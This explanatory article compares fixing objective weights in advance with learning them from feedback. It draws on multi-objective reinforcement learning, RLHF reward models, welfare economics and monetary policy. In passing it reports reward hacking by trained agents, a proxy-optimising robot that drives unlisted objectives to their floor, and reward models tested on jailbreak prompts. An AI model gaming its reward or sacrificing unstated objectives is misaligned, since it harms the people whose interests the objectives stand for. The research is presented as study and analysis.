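# Fixing objective weights before deployment or learning them from feedback afterward

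## What objective weights are and when they can be chosen

An objective weight is a number that specifies how much one unit of one goal counts relative to one unit of another. Any system or policy with more than one goal needs weights, even if nobody writes them down, because pursuing one goal further eventually means giving up some of another. For example, a dam operator wants to generate electricity and prevent flooding in the valley, and a finance ministry wants to help poor regions and encourage growth. Designers can fix the weights before deployment (when the system starts to affect real people), or they can let the system learn them from people's choices, ratings and votes once it is running. Many systems do some of each.

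### A town with two plans

Suppose a town can afford one of two plans. Plan X scores 8 on health and 3 on roads, and plan Y scores 5 on health and 7 on roads. Health and roads are the objectives. To rank the plans, the council gives health a weight w and roads the remaining 1 − w, multiplies each score by its weight, and adds the results. Plan X then totals 8w + 3(1 − w), or 3 + 5w, and plan Y totals 5w + 7(1 − w), or 7 − 2w. If w is 0.7, X wins by 6.5 to 5.6. If w is 0.5, Y wins by 6 to 5.5. The plans tie at w = 4/7, about 0.57, so the council chooses X when w is higher than that and Y when it is lower.

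A scalarisation is any rule that turns several scores into one. The weighted sum is the most common, though it does not suit every set of preferences. Plans X and Y both lie on the Pareto front, the set of options in which no objective can improve without another getting worse, so the council cannot choose between them from the scores alone. A plan Z with 4 on health and 3 on roads would lie off the front, because X does better on health and no worse on roads, and the council could drop Z without discussing weights.

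A weight also means little apart from the scale it multiplies. If the town's surveyor marks roads out of 100 instead of 10, so that X scores 30 and Y scores 70, Y wins by 24.5 to 14.6 even with a health weight of 0.7. British government guidance on comparing policy options, *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases*, addresses this with "swing weighting", in which stakeholders weight the gap between the best and worst option on each criterion rather than the criterion in the abstract. For example, a family that cares a great deal about safety should still give it little weight when choosing among cars that are about equally safe. The guidance also gives an example in which changing the weights reverses the order of two options. With weights of 25, 50, 10 and 15 per cent on four criteria, option A leads option C by 85 to 78.5; with 20, 60, 10 and 10 per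 cent, C leads by 83 to 82.5.

### What plays the part of a weight

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward over time. The reward is usually a single number, so someone has already combined the objectives. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a reservoir with a hydroelectric plant. Engineers assign a large penalty to a flood, a positive reward to power output and a negative reward to unmet irrigation demand. These numbers are the weights. The engineers train the agent, look at what it does, and change the weights until its behaviour is acceptable.

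Multi-objective reinforcement learning keeps the rewards apart, as a list with one entry per objective. The value of a policy is then a list too: the total of each reward that the policy can expect to collect, with later rewards usually counting for less. Weights enter as a separate step. For a weight list w and a value list V the score is

u(V) = w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + …

where the weights are positive and sum to 1. This is the town's calculation with more terms, except that the agent's behaviour also responds to the weights, and not always in proportion. An operator who wants twice the power cannot count on getting it by doubling the weight on power, as Hayes and colleagues point out.

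For many tasks, nobody can write down the reward. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers cannot state what people want from an AI model's answer as a precise formula, so they use people's preferences between answers as a stand-in. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) describes the procedure, which begins when a model produces two answers to the same prompt and a person marks the better one. From many such comparisons, developers train a reward model, which scores each answer so that the gap between two scores predicts which answer people will choose. Equal scores predict an even split; under the usual logistic formula, a gap of 1 predicts that about 73 per cent will choose the higher-scoring answer. Developers then use reinforcement learning to train the original model to produce answers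 that score well. Nobody sets any weights in this procedure, but the reward model still contains a trade-off between qualities such as accuracy and warmth. If the people comparing answers kept choosing a curt, accurate answer over a warm, vague one, the reward model will score accuracy above warmth.

In welfare economics, a person's weight is the value society puts on an additional dollar of consumption for that person, as Saez and Stantcheva (2013) define it in *Generalized Social Marginal Welfare Weights for Optimal Tax Theory*. To judge a small tax reform, an economist multiplies each person's gain or loss in money by that person's weight and adds up the results. Suppose a reform costs a rich person $100 but delivers only $70 to a poor person because people change how much they earn. With equal weights of 1, the sum is −30 and the reform fails. With a weight of 1.5 on the poor person and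 0.5 on the rich person, the sum is 105 − 50 = 55 and the reform passes. Only the ratio between weights matters, so doubling all of them doesn't change whether a reform passes.

Governments sometimes publish the weights they use in budgeting. India's Finance Commission, a constitutional body that the president appoints every five years, recommends a formula for dividing central taxes among the states. For 2026 to 2031, according to PRS's *Report Summary*, the formula gives 42.5 per cent of the weight to how far a state's income per head falls short of that of the three richest large states, 17.5 per cent to population, and 10 per cent each to demographic performance, area, forest and contribution to national output. Because these weights divide money among the states, a small change in one of them moves only a little money, whereas in the town example a change from 0.58 to 0.56 replaces one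 whole plan with the other.

Most budgets don't state a formula, so an observer can only infer the weights from the decisions. If the council builds X, anyone who accepts the scores can conclude that it gave health a weight of at least 4/7. Economists call a weight inferred this way a revealed preference. *(Machine) Learning What Policies Value* (2022) applies the idea to cash transfers in Mexico, where the outcomes being weighed are household consumption, children's sick days and missed school days.

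### Who supplies the weights, and when

"Fixed before deployment" describes when the weights are chosen, while "learned from feedback" mostly describes who supplies them. These are separate questions, and their answers combine in four ways.

Designers can supply the weights before deployment, as the reservoir engineers do. Affected people can also supply them beforehand, if developers collect comparisons from human annotators, train a reward model on them and freeze it before release. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) distinguishes "offline" learning from human feedback, which uses a ready-made set of comparisons, from "online" learning, which gathers more during training. Both can finish before release, so "online" in this literature does not mean "after deployment".

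After deployment, designers can revise the weights. The Finance Commission cut the weight on income distance from 45 to 42.5 per cent when its last five-year period ended, and it added contribution to national output as a criterion. India's Ministry of Finance, in its *Explanatory Memorandum as to the Action Taken on the Recommendations* (2026), recorded the government's acceptance of the criteria and weights two months before they took effect. Such weights still count as fixed because they don't change between formal revisions. Lastly, affected people can supply the weights while the system runs. Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose an agent that watches a user's face and listens for nonverbal sounds after each action, and shifts its priorities when it detects displeasure. The paper describes this design but does not test it.

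The reservoir engineers and the face-reading agent show the sharpest contrast between fixing weights in advance and learning them afterwards, because both the people and the timing differ. If the agent did better, that alone would not show whether the people or the timing was responsible. A frozen reward model differs from the engineers' penalties only in who supplied the judgements, and the Indian formula differs from them only in that someone revisits it.

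Much of the argument in the literature is about who should choose the weights. Hayes and colleagues object that when engineers guess at a scalar reward, they make decisions that belong to others, such as the government responsible for the reservoir. *Distributional weighting and welfare-equity tradeoffs* distinguishes two kinds of weights. It treats "utility-weights", which correct for the fact that a dollar means less to a rich person than to a poor one, as a proper part of cost-benefit analysis. It leaves "equity-weights", which express extra concern for the disadvantaged, to democratically accountable decision makers. In *What is the public's social welfare function?*, Layard and Oparina (2026) asked 2,068 British adults how much it matters to raise someone's life satisfaction by one point from different starting levels on a scale of 0 to 10. With the step from 2 to 3 set at 100, the median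 answer for the step from 9 to 10 was 49. Saez and Stantcheva take society's preferences as given. All of these positions are compatible with either fixing the weights before deployment or learning them afterward.

### Before, during or after training

Hayes and colleagues sort methods by when the user expresses preferences. In an *a priori* method, the user states preferences before training, and the agent learns one policy to suit them. In an *a posteriori* method, the agent first learns a set of policies, and the user then picks one. An *interactive* method lets the user state and revise preferences during training. With the Q-steering algorithm, for instance, the user sets a target combination of results, sees what the agent has found achievable, and adjusts the target.

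These labels describe whether the choice comes before or after training, not deployment. A water board that picks from a set of trained dam policies chooses *a posteriori*, even though it chooses before any of them is used to run the dam.

An *a posteriori* method needs a coverage set, which contains a best policy for every way the user might weigh the objectives. For the town, this set contains only X and Y, since X is best for every health weight above 4/7 and Y for every weight below. In larger problems, a single trained policy can replace the whole set by taking the weights as an input. *Controllability in preference-conditioned multi-objective reinforcement learning* (2026) describes the usual training method, which draws new weights for each episode so that the policy learns to behave suitably under all of them. Such a policy could let a self-driving car suit each passenger's balance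 of speed, comfort and fuel without retraining, an example from Teoh, Varakantham and Vamplew (2025), in *On Generalization Across Environments in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*.

Choosing weights late is appealing when people cannot say in advance what they want. Rădulescu, Mannion and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Objective Multi-Agent Decision Making*, give the example of a seriously ill patient, who could hardly say exactly how to weigh the chance of a cure against the side effects but can choose among actual treatments. Choosing late takes more computation, because the agent must learn many policies, of which the user may want only one. When the preferences are known and unlikely to change, Hayes and colleagues recommend learning a single policy.

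Their "review and adjust" scenario is for a user who is unsure of the weights and may also change them. The agent learns a coverage set, the user selects a policy, and before the policy runs the user reviews the selection and can switch. The review may also show that the list of objectives is wrong. In their example, a city trains an agent to control traffic with pollution as one objective, then sees on a map that pollution is high around a school. The city splits the objective in two, one for the whole area and one for sensitive places. Reweighting the original objectives could not have had the same effect. Harland and colleagues start from this scenario but have the agent review the selection instead of the user. The agent can switch between the trained policies but does not change them.

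### Drift, gaming and hidden value choices

One of three tests that apply to both approaches is drift, a growing gap between the weights in use and the weights people would endorse, caused by changes in the world, the people or the weights. A town that fixed the weight on health at 0.7 may keep building plans like X for fifteen years while its bridges decay and most residents come to prefer 0.5. A town that relearns its weights every month from an online poll can also drift if young parents answer more often than others and push the weight on health up to 0.8. Even faithful feedback arrives late, so a system that corrects itself after each complaint stays, in Harland and colleagues' words, "one step behind".

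Gaming means raising the measured score, or shaping the feedback, without delivering what the score was meant to track. Under fixed weights, a health department that knows its score counts clinic visits can book every patient twice. Under learned weights, a paving contractor can have its staff flood the poll with responses. The trained agent itself may also find behaviour that earns reward without doing the job, which researchers call reward hacking. Harland and colleagues warn that learning from human feedback may be especially prone to reward hacking, and that the problem could be harder to see when an agent reviews its own conduct.

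A hidden value choice is a judgement about what matters that is built into a technical setting and never stated as a judgement. The surveyor's 100-point road scale was one. The Indian formula contains another, in addition to its published weights. It measures a state's contribution to national output by the square root of the state's output, so a state with four times its neighbour's output gets only twice the share on that criterion. Learned weights also depend on such settings. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) points out that when users pick the weights after training, developers have already decided which weights to train the model on and how to rescale each reward before weighting it. A user who later moves a slider between helpfulness and harmlessness sees neither setting. One method the paper discusses worked best on one benchmark when the weights used in training were evenly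 spread, and on another when they were mostly lopsided.

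## What theory says about weights fixed in advance

No matter how carefully designers choose the weights, a weighted sum cannot select some options on the Pareto front, and its results depend on the units of the scores.

### Options that no weights select

Suppose three options score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. All three are on the Pareto front, because moving from any of them to another lowers one score. With a weight of w on the first objective and 1 − w on the second, the options total 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Either w or 1 − w is at least a half, so one of the extreme options totals at least 5, and (4, 4) never has the highest total. Someone who wants the balanced option needs a different scalarisation, such as ranking options by their lower score, which gives (4, 4) a 4 and the others 0.

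In *A Generalized Algorithm for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Policy Adaptation*, Yang, Sun and Narasimhan (2019) use the term "convex coverage set" for the options that at least one set of weights selects. On a graph, these options lie where the front bulges outwards, while an option like (4, 4) lies in a dent.

The dent matters less if the user can mix the options. Choosing (10, 0) half the time and (0, 10) the other half gives an average of (5, 5), which beats (4, 4) on both objectives. Hayes and colleagues give the example of a daily commuter, who may want to balance time, cost and comfort over many journeys or within each one. A commuter who cares only about the average can use equal weights, which score the two extremes equally, and alternate between them. Alternating doesn't help a commuter who cares about each journey, because every journey would score 0 on one objective.

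Other scalarisations are harder to build into a reward. A weighted sum gives the same total whether designers apply it to each day's scores or to the final totals, but the lower-score rule may not. If an agent scores (10, 0) on Monday and (0, 10) on Tuesday, its totals are (10, 10) and the rule gives 10, but applying the rule to each day and adding the results gives 0. Hayes and colleagues point out that, for this reason, many standard algorithms cannot handle such preferences once designers have reduced the objectives to a single reward.

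### Units

Marking roads out of 100 reversed the town's choice, but just doubling the roads scores would be enough to reverse it. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, plan Y would then beat plan X by 7.7 to 7.4. The council would have to halve the weight on roads relative to health to cancel the doubling.

Changing the scalarisation does not necessarily help. Ranking the plans by their lower score puts Y first before the doubling (5 against 3) and X first after it (6 against 5). Multiplying the scores puts Y first both times, because both products double. But the ranking by product depends on where each scale starts. Adding 10 points to every original roads score would put X ahead by 104 to 85, though it would not change the ranking by weighted sum.

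In *Closing the intent-to-behavior gap via Fulfillment Priority Logic*, El Mabsout, Abdelgawad and Mancuso (2025) score every objective from 0 to 1, where 1 means the system has fully achieved it. This makes the scores comparable, but a designer still has to decide what counts as full achievement, and El Mabsout and colleagues warn that a poor choice will distort the priorities.

### When the exact weights matter

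Exact weights matter little when the objectives rise and fall together. The psychologist Robyn Dawes made a related point about prediction in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979). Dawes argued that adding up standardised scores with equal weights often predicts outcomes such as students' grades about as well as using statistically fitted weights, as long as each weight has the right sign.

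A short calculation shows why. Suppose two objectives are on scales with the same spread, and one total gives them weights of 0.7 and 0.3 while another weights them equally. If the correlation between the objectives is 0.8, the two totals have a correlation of 0.99, so they rank options almost identically. The correlation between the totals falls to 0.93 if the objectives are uncorrelated, and to 0.64 if their correlation is −0.8.

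Choosing a policy usually resembles the last case. Any two plans on the Pareto front trade one objective against another, and training pushes an agent towards the front by using up the improvements that help every objective at once. Dawes could also check a prediction against the grades that students went on to get, but no such check exists for a judgement about how to value health against roads.

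El Mabsout and colleagues give a small model of objectives in conflict. Efforts b₁ and b₂, each between 0 and 1, produce scores of

f₁ = b₁(1 − αb₂) and f₂ = b₂(1 − αb₁)

where α is the strength of the competition. At full strength (α = 1), efforts of a half on each give both objectives 0.25, while full effort on one gives it 1 and the other 0. A weighted sum therefore always goes to an extreme. Weights of 0.51 and 0.49 give the first objective everything, and swapping them gives everything to the second. In a survey that El Mabsout and colleagues cite, 92 per cent of reinforcement learning experts relied on trial and error to design rewards. In this model, such a designer would see the behaviour jump from one extreme to the other with nothing in between. El Mabsout and colleagues replace the sum with averages that lean towards the lower score. One of these, the square root of the product,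 gives the extremes 0 and the even split 0.25.

A small weight on the wrong goal can also do great damage. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can reach a final goal worth M but must then spend a very long time in an ordinary state. An intermediate goal is useful only because it leads to the final one. If designers credit the intermediate goal with M/20, the agent earns the most reward by staying there and collecting M/20 at every step. If the wait after each success lasted 1,000 steps, pursuing the final goal would earn about M/1,000 per step. The example depends on that long wait and on an agent that maximises its average reward.

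### Preparing a policy for every set of weights

Designers who don't know the right weights can prepare a coverage set and choose the weights later. For the three options above, the set contains only the two extremes, and the best option switches from one to the other at w = 0.5. Choosing the weights later therefore still excludes (4, 4).

Yang and colleagues replace the set with a single neural network that takes the weights as an input. For each action, the network estimates how much of each objective the agent will go on to collect. An earlier method updated the estimates for one set of weights at a time, so a good route found under one set did not help with the others. To update the estimates for one set of weights, the new method searches the estimates for all weights and keeps whichever scores best under that set. Yang and colleagues prove that repeating this update leads to optimal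 estimates for every set of weights, but a full search is infeasible in practice, so they approximate it. After training, a person can state the weights, or the agent can infer them from a few trials in which it sees only a single total reward.

Exploring alternative policies can reveal better ones. Hayes and colleagues compare two studies of a wet clutch, which should engage quickly and smoothly. The first used a single reward and got acceptable results. The second tried several scalarisations with different settings and found some policies better than the first study's.

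Keeping the objectives separate also makes mistakes easier to trace. Suppose a household robot breaks a vase. If the robot uses a single reward, its owner can learn only that swerving would have scored 3.451 points less. If it estimates each objective separately, the owner might see that swerving would have saved the vase but raised the chance of bumping into the dog by 0.5 per cent. The owner could then dispute either the estimate or the weight.

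Switching to another policy later can be expensive or disruptive, however. Hayes and colleagues give the example of military purchasing, where a truck may take a week to build and a submarine more than ten years. A government that changes its priorities partway through pays for the changed orders and for retraining, and its forces may be unbalanced in the meantime. The plan that would have been best from the start under the new weights may therefore no longer be the best one to switch to.

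### Objectives missing from the list

A coverage set accounts for every weighting of the listed objectives but leaves out any objective that isn't listed. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) study what happens when the list is incomplete. In their model, a person cares about L objectives but can give a robot only a proxy, a score that depends on fewer of them. More of any objective is better for the person, and more of any listed objective raises the proxy. Resources are limited, and each objective has a minimum value. The robot keeps raising the proxy towards its highest feasible value and can take any route to get there.

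If the robot settles in a final state, every unlisted objective ends up at its floor. If one were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to improve a listed objective and raise the proxy further, so the state would not be final. This argument does not depend on the weights on the listed objectives, so adjusting them cannot prevent the result.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility, meaning how good the outcome is for the designers, is the sum of the four scores, and the squares of the scores can add up to at most 100. Suppose no score can fall below 0, the scores start at 3, 3, 6 and 6, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement. The system first uses spare resources and then takes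 evenly from diversity and well-being, and the total rises from 18 to 20, when all four scores reach 5. After that, diversity and well-being lose more than revenue and engagement gain, so the total falls. The system stops with revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of about 14.1.

According to the main theorem, optimising an incomplete proxy eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level, however low, if some objective missing from the proxy can fall low enough. The theorem assumes that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than any given standard.

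The proviso about floors matters, as an example in Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* shows. True utility is x + y, the floors are 0, and 2ˣ + 2ʸ can be at most 20. Maximising x alone ends near (4.25, 0), which lowers true utility from a start of (3, 3) but raises it slightly from (2, 2). Neth also objects that the theorem's assumption rules out any utility function with a lower limit, although proxies can fail even when utility has one.

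Neth proposes a different condition, that some unlisted objective is above its floor today and every feasible state with that objective at its floor is worse than today. If this condition holds, optimising the proxy eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing. The start at (3, 3) meets the condition and the start at (2, 2) does not. Both results concern the long run, and neither shows how soon the decline begins.

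Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that two remedies work in their model if returns also diminish smoothly. One is to stop the robot from changing any unlisted objective. Every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, but designers would have to protect many things they have not identified.

The other remedy is to update the proxy. At regular intervals, the person looks at the state of the world and either gives the robot a new proxy or switches it off. A robot that may waste resources could destroy a great deal of diversity for a tiny gain in revenue before the first review, so the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. If the robot wastes nothing, the person should list in the proxy the objectives that currently bring the most utility per unit of resource. Each round then increases utility, as long as the robot moves slowly compared with the reviews and the best unlisted objective still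 brings less utility per unit than the listed ones. In the recommendation example, revenue and engagement are the right objectives to list when they stand at 3, but not after they pass 5.

Combining the remedies gives the strongest result. If the person lists only the objectives that yield the most and the least per unit of resource, and the robot keeps the others unchanged, repeated updates lead to the best feasible state.

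These proofs support revising weights, but they don't show that a system should learn them from feedback. The person in the model sees every objective, knows the true utility function and resets the proxy deliberately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave human error and disagreement between people to later work. Neth objects that anyone who could measure all the objectives and their utility would hardly need a proxy, and suggests the less demanding rule of stopping optimisation when things start to get worse. Even this rule requires people to notice a decline, which may appear late or have a cause other than the optimisation.

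The theorem applies best to a trained system that optimises hard and can affect things its designers left out of its objective. A weaker optimiser may stop while true utility is still rising.

### The case for commitment

Frequent updating causes another problem when people can anticipate the updates. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) describe a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. But once houses are there, dams and levees are worth their cost. If people expect the government to do whatever is best at the time, they build houses, and the government then builds the dams and levees. If the government could bind itself in advance not to build them, nobody would build houses there.

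Economists call this problem time inconsistency, in which the plan that is best beforehand is no longer best when it is time to carry it out. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott's Contribution to Dynamic Macroeconomics* (2004) gives the example of taxes on savings. A government may promise a moderate tax on capital, but after people have saved, its best choice is to tax capital as heavily as it can, because existing savings cannot shrink in response. People who foresee this save nothing, and the government has to raise all its revenue from wages.

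Kydland and Prescott's main example is inflation. They argued it with a graph, and later economists added a formula for the loss that society wants to minimise. In one version, π is inflation, y is output relative to its normal level, and the loss is

½π² + ½λ(y − k)²

Society wants inflation, π, to be zero and output to be k above normal, and it puts weight λ on output. Workers and firms agree on wages in advance, based on the inflation they expect, πᵉ. Only unexpected inflation raises output above normal, by y = π − πᵉ.

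A central bank with discretion chooses π after the wage agreements. It takes πᵉ as given and minimises the loss, which means setting the derivative to zero:

π + λ(π − πᵉ − k) = 0

With λ = 1 and k = 4, the bank's best inflation rate is 2 if people expect zero, 3 if they expect 2, and 3.5 if they expect 3. Expectations are correct only when π = πᵉ, and the equation then gives π = λk = 4. Output is π − πᵉ = 0, so the country gets inflation and no extra output, at a loss of 8 + 8 = 16. A bank that could commit to zero inflation would have the same output and a loss of only 8. It would also have a reason to break that commitment, because choosing 2 when people expected zero would reduce the loss to 4.

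The weight on output is 1 throughout this example, with or without discretion, so the benefit comes from fixing the action in advance, and fixing the weight alone achieves nothing. Kydland and Prescott assume an agreed, unchanging social objective, so their argument does not directly support fixed weights over learned ones. It becomes relevant to that choice when people can change the feedback by acting first. Once families live in the flood plain, they will sincerely rate flood protection highly, and a system that learns from their ratings will favour the levees.

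The argument also holds only if people look ahead. Kydland and Prescott contrast economic planning with a game against nature, in which nobody anticipates the planner's moves. Rainfall does not depend on what a dam operator will do next year, so a trained reservoir agent that faces only the weather gains nothing from commitment. But farmers downstream may plant thirstier crops if they learn that the agent always releases extra water in a drought. A frozen policy can solve this problem, but only if the farmers believe that its owner won't retrain it.

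### Handing an agent different weights

Binding the bank completely has a disadvantage when the economy suffers shocks. Suppose output is y = π − πᵉ + e, where e is a random shock, zero on average, that the bank observes after wages are agreed. A bank that must deliver zero inflation cannot cushion the shock. Rogoff (1985), in *The Optimal Degree of Commitment to an Intermediate Monetary Target*, proposed leaving the bank free to respond but appointing a central banker who cares more about inflation than society does.

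In the formula above, this means giving the banker a weight b on output that is lower than society's λ. Average inflation falls from λk to bk. In exchange, the banker cushions shocks less, so a shock moves output by e/(1 + b) instead of e/(1 + λ). If σ² is the variance of the shocks, society's expected loss is lowest when

bk²(1 + b)³ = σ²(λ − b)

The best b always lies between 0 and λ, which matches Rogoff's finding that the ideal banker puts a "large, but finite" weight on inflation. For example, with λ = 1, k = 4 and σ² = 54, the best b is 0.5.

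| Arrangement | Average inflation | Society's expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Banker with society's weight on output (1) | 4 | 29.5 |
| Banker with half that weight (0.5) | 2 | 25 |
| Inflation fixed at zero | 0 | 35 |
| Banker with society's weight and an inflation target of −4 | 0 | 21.5 |

Fixing inflation at zero is the worst arrangement here because the shocks are large. The best one leaves the weight alone and lowers the inflation target by the expected excess inflation, as *Optimal Inflation Targets, 'Conservative' Central Banks, and Linear Inflation Contracts* proposes. This removes the excess without weakening the response to shocks, as long as today's output does not affect tomorrow's. Herrendorf and Lockwood, in *Rogoff's "conservative" central banker restored*, find that a changed weight can still help if wage setters learn something about a shock before they sign contracts. The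 excess inflation then varies, and a fixed target may not remove all of it.

Hughes Hallett and Proske (2018), in *Conservative central banks*, calculate from Rogoff's model that the central banker should be almost twice as averse to inflation as society, but less so in countries where output is volatile. This logic also applies to welfare weights. Chang finds that in an economy where people differ in wealth, society should offset the same bias towards inflation by choosing a central banker who is less egalitarian than itself and gives extra weight to people with more nominal wealth.

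A central banker of Rogoff's kind still needs judgement. Debelle and Fischer, in *How Independent Should a Central Bank Be*, point out that a technical institute would be enough to carry out a complete rule for responding to shocks. They also warn that a bank can put too much weight on inflation. In three periods of falling inflation between 1965 and 1986, Germany, whose central bank was highly independent, lost between 2.6 and 3.6 per cent of GDP for each percentage point of reduction. The United States lost between 1.8 and 3.0 per cent per point in four such periods between 1969 and 1993.

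Rogoff's result means that a trained system does not always serve people best by copying their weights accurately. His reason for changing the weights applies only when people anticipate what the system will do, so it would not justify changing them for an agent whose results depend on the weather and not on people's expectations. Changing the weights also makes hidden value choices harder to detect. An observer who inferred society's weight on output from the banker's decisions in the table's second row would get 0.5, but the true weight is 1.

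Fixed weights can also become outdated. *Risks to Central-Bank Independence* (Rogoff, 2021) discusses the Taylor rule, a 1993 formula that sets interest rates from inflation and output with fixed weights. Rogoff argues that conditions later required at least twice as much weight on output as on inflation, and that a legal duty to follow the original formula would have been highly problematic. Any reasonable rule must therefore allow its parameters to change, but this also allows the opportunism that worried Kydland and Prescott. One compromise is an escape clause, which suspends the rule after a shock above a stated size. Rogoff believes that central banks' failure to use one quickly in 2008 made the recession deeper and longer.

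## What theory says about weights learned from feedback

A system that learns its weights from feedback can, in principle, adapt to changes that would make fixed weights outdated. But people give this feedback as choices, so designers need a model of how choices depend on weights and a rule for combining the answers of people who disagree.

### From choices to a weight

The usual model is the Bradley-Terry model, the logistic formula behind most reward models. It works with log-odds: the logarithm of the share of people who choose one option divided by the share who choose the other. The model sets the log-odds equal to the difference between the options' totals. In the town, plan X totals 3 + 5w and plan Y totals 7 − 2w, where w is the weight on health, so the log-odds of choosing X are

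(3 + 5w) − (7 − 2w) = 7w − 4

If 60 per cent of residents choose X, the log-odds are ln(60/40), or about 0.41. Solving 7w − 4 = 0.41 gives w = 0.63, which is above 4/7, so the council builds X. With many pairs of plans, no single w reproduces every share exactly, so a program looks for the w that makes the observed choices most probable.

The estimated weight may not be one that anyone in the town holds. Suppose 60 per cent of residents care only about health and always choose X, while 40 per cent care only about roads and always choose Y. The estimate is again 0.63. If all the residents were indifferent and chose by tossing a coin, half would choose X and the estimate would be 0.57. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that people who rate AI outputs often give answers that reflect no genuine preference, and that developers should check for this before they combine the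 answers.

The estimate also depends on how often each group gives feedback. If the roads group answers twice as often, there are 80 answers for Y to every 60 for X. The estimate falls to 0.53 and the council builds Y, although nobody has changed their mind. Uneven turnout can have the same effect in a budget vote.

The calculation so far also relies on an assumption about noise. The log-odds are β(7w − 4), where β measures how consistently people choose the option they value more, and the calculation set β to 1. With β = 0.5, the same 60 per cent implies a weight of 0.69, and with β = 2 it implies 0.60. X wins at all three values of β, but the choice of β may change the next decision. Suppose the town must choose between a clinic that scores 2 points more on health and a bridge that scores 4 points more on roads. The clinic wins if w is above 2/3, so a council that assumed β = 0.5 would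 build the clinic and one that assumed β = 1 would build the bridge.

If one weight describes everybody, choices between several pairs can reveal both β and w. No single weight describes everybody in the divided town, where 60 per cent would choose the clinic over the bridge. With β = 1, that comparison alone gives a weight of 0.73 rather than 0.63, so the learned weight depends partly on which comparisons the designers ask for.

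Some methods learn from comparisons without learning weights. In *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025), a teacher compares two stretches of behaviour under a stated set of weights. The program learns how each stretch scores on each objective, and the weights remain an input.

### The Borda count

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell proved in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that a reward model trained on comparisons pooled from different people ranks the options by their Borda count. An option's Borda count is the share of comparisons it wins, averaged over all the other options. The proof assumes unlimited data and pairs drawn evenly at random.

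The Borda count can make a decision depend on options that nobody wants. Suppose the town's questionnaire includes a plan V that scores 4 on health and 6 on roads, so that Y beats it on both. Residents who care only about health rank the plans X, Y, V, and those who care only about roads rank them Y, V, X. X wins 60 per cent of its comparisons with each rival. Y wins 40 per cent of its comparisons with X and all of those with V, an average of 70 per cent, so the Borda count ranks Y first. Fitting a single health weight to the three comparisons also leads the council to build Y, because the weight falls from 0.63 to 0.56.

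Pooling can also override a minority's strong interest. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a company that trains a college-admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. If 80 students each lose 1 point of utility from seeing the information and 20 each gain 10, showing it adds 120 points in total, but students prefer the answer without it in 80 per cent of comparisons.

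The learned ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's departures from the average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution for every option. The Pell Grant case doesn't meet this condition, because opinions about the grant differ far more than opinions about most other content. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method that uses only pooled comparisons, and always returns the same ranking for the same data, can recover the ranking by average utility in every case. They add that giving less weight to extreme preferences is not always a fault, since a system that favors people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

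Pooling feedback can hide differences between objectives, just as it can hide differences between people. In one dataset from the AI company Anthropic, people compared some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on each part and on both together, then tested them on "jailbreaks", prompts that trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The model trained on helpfulness scored the harmful answer higher for 52 per cent of the prompts, the one trained on harmlessness for 4 per cent, and the one trained on both for 25 per cent. The harmlessness model did no better than chance at judging helpfulness. Training on the combined data therefore produced a trade-off between the two objectives that no developer had chosen.

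They then trained a model to predict a range of scores for each answer, with a wide range where the comparisons conflict. Ranking answers by the low end of the range cut the jailbreak figure to 13 per cent, while accuracy on helpfulness was 66 per cent instead of 68. This remedy is itself a value choice, because it puts extra weight on whichever objective an answer serves worst.

### How much pooling can lose

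Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure how much average utility a method can lose. They scale each person's utility for each option from 0 to 1. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method delivers. A distortion of 1 means no loss, and a distortion of 2 means the method may deliver only half the average utility that was possible.

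The bounds depend on β. If each person answers only one comparison and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β)/(1 − e^−β)

If training can change the model by any amount, the distortion of standard learning from human feedback is at most the square of this number.

| β | Chance of choosing an option worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest distortion any method can guarantee | Upper limit for standard learning |
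|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The possible loss grows as people choose more consistently, because mistakes help reveal how strong a preference is. People make more mistakes when two options are worth nearly the same to them, so when mistakes are rare, mild and strong preferences are hard to tell apart.

For example, suppose β = 5 and 20 per cent of people value option A at 1 and everything else at 0. The other 80 per cent value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always chooses A, while the majority chooses against it only 62 per cent of the time. The pooled answers therefore split almost evenly between A and any rival, even though A is worth 0.2 on average and each rival 0.08. If each person answers only once, the data cannot be used to tell which option is A.

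Standard learning can do much worse when developers keep the trained model close to its original behaviour, as they usually do. Gölz and colleagues construct a case in which people compare one answer far more often than the others, so the reward model scores only that answer accurately. The original model hardly ever gives that answer, so training can do little more than choose among the inaccurately scored ones. In such cases, distortion can grow exponentially with β.

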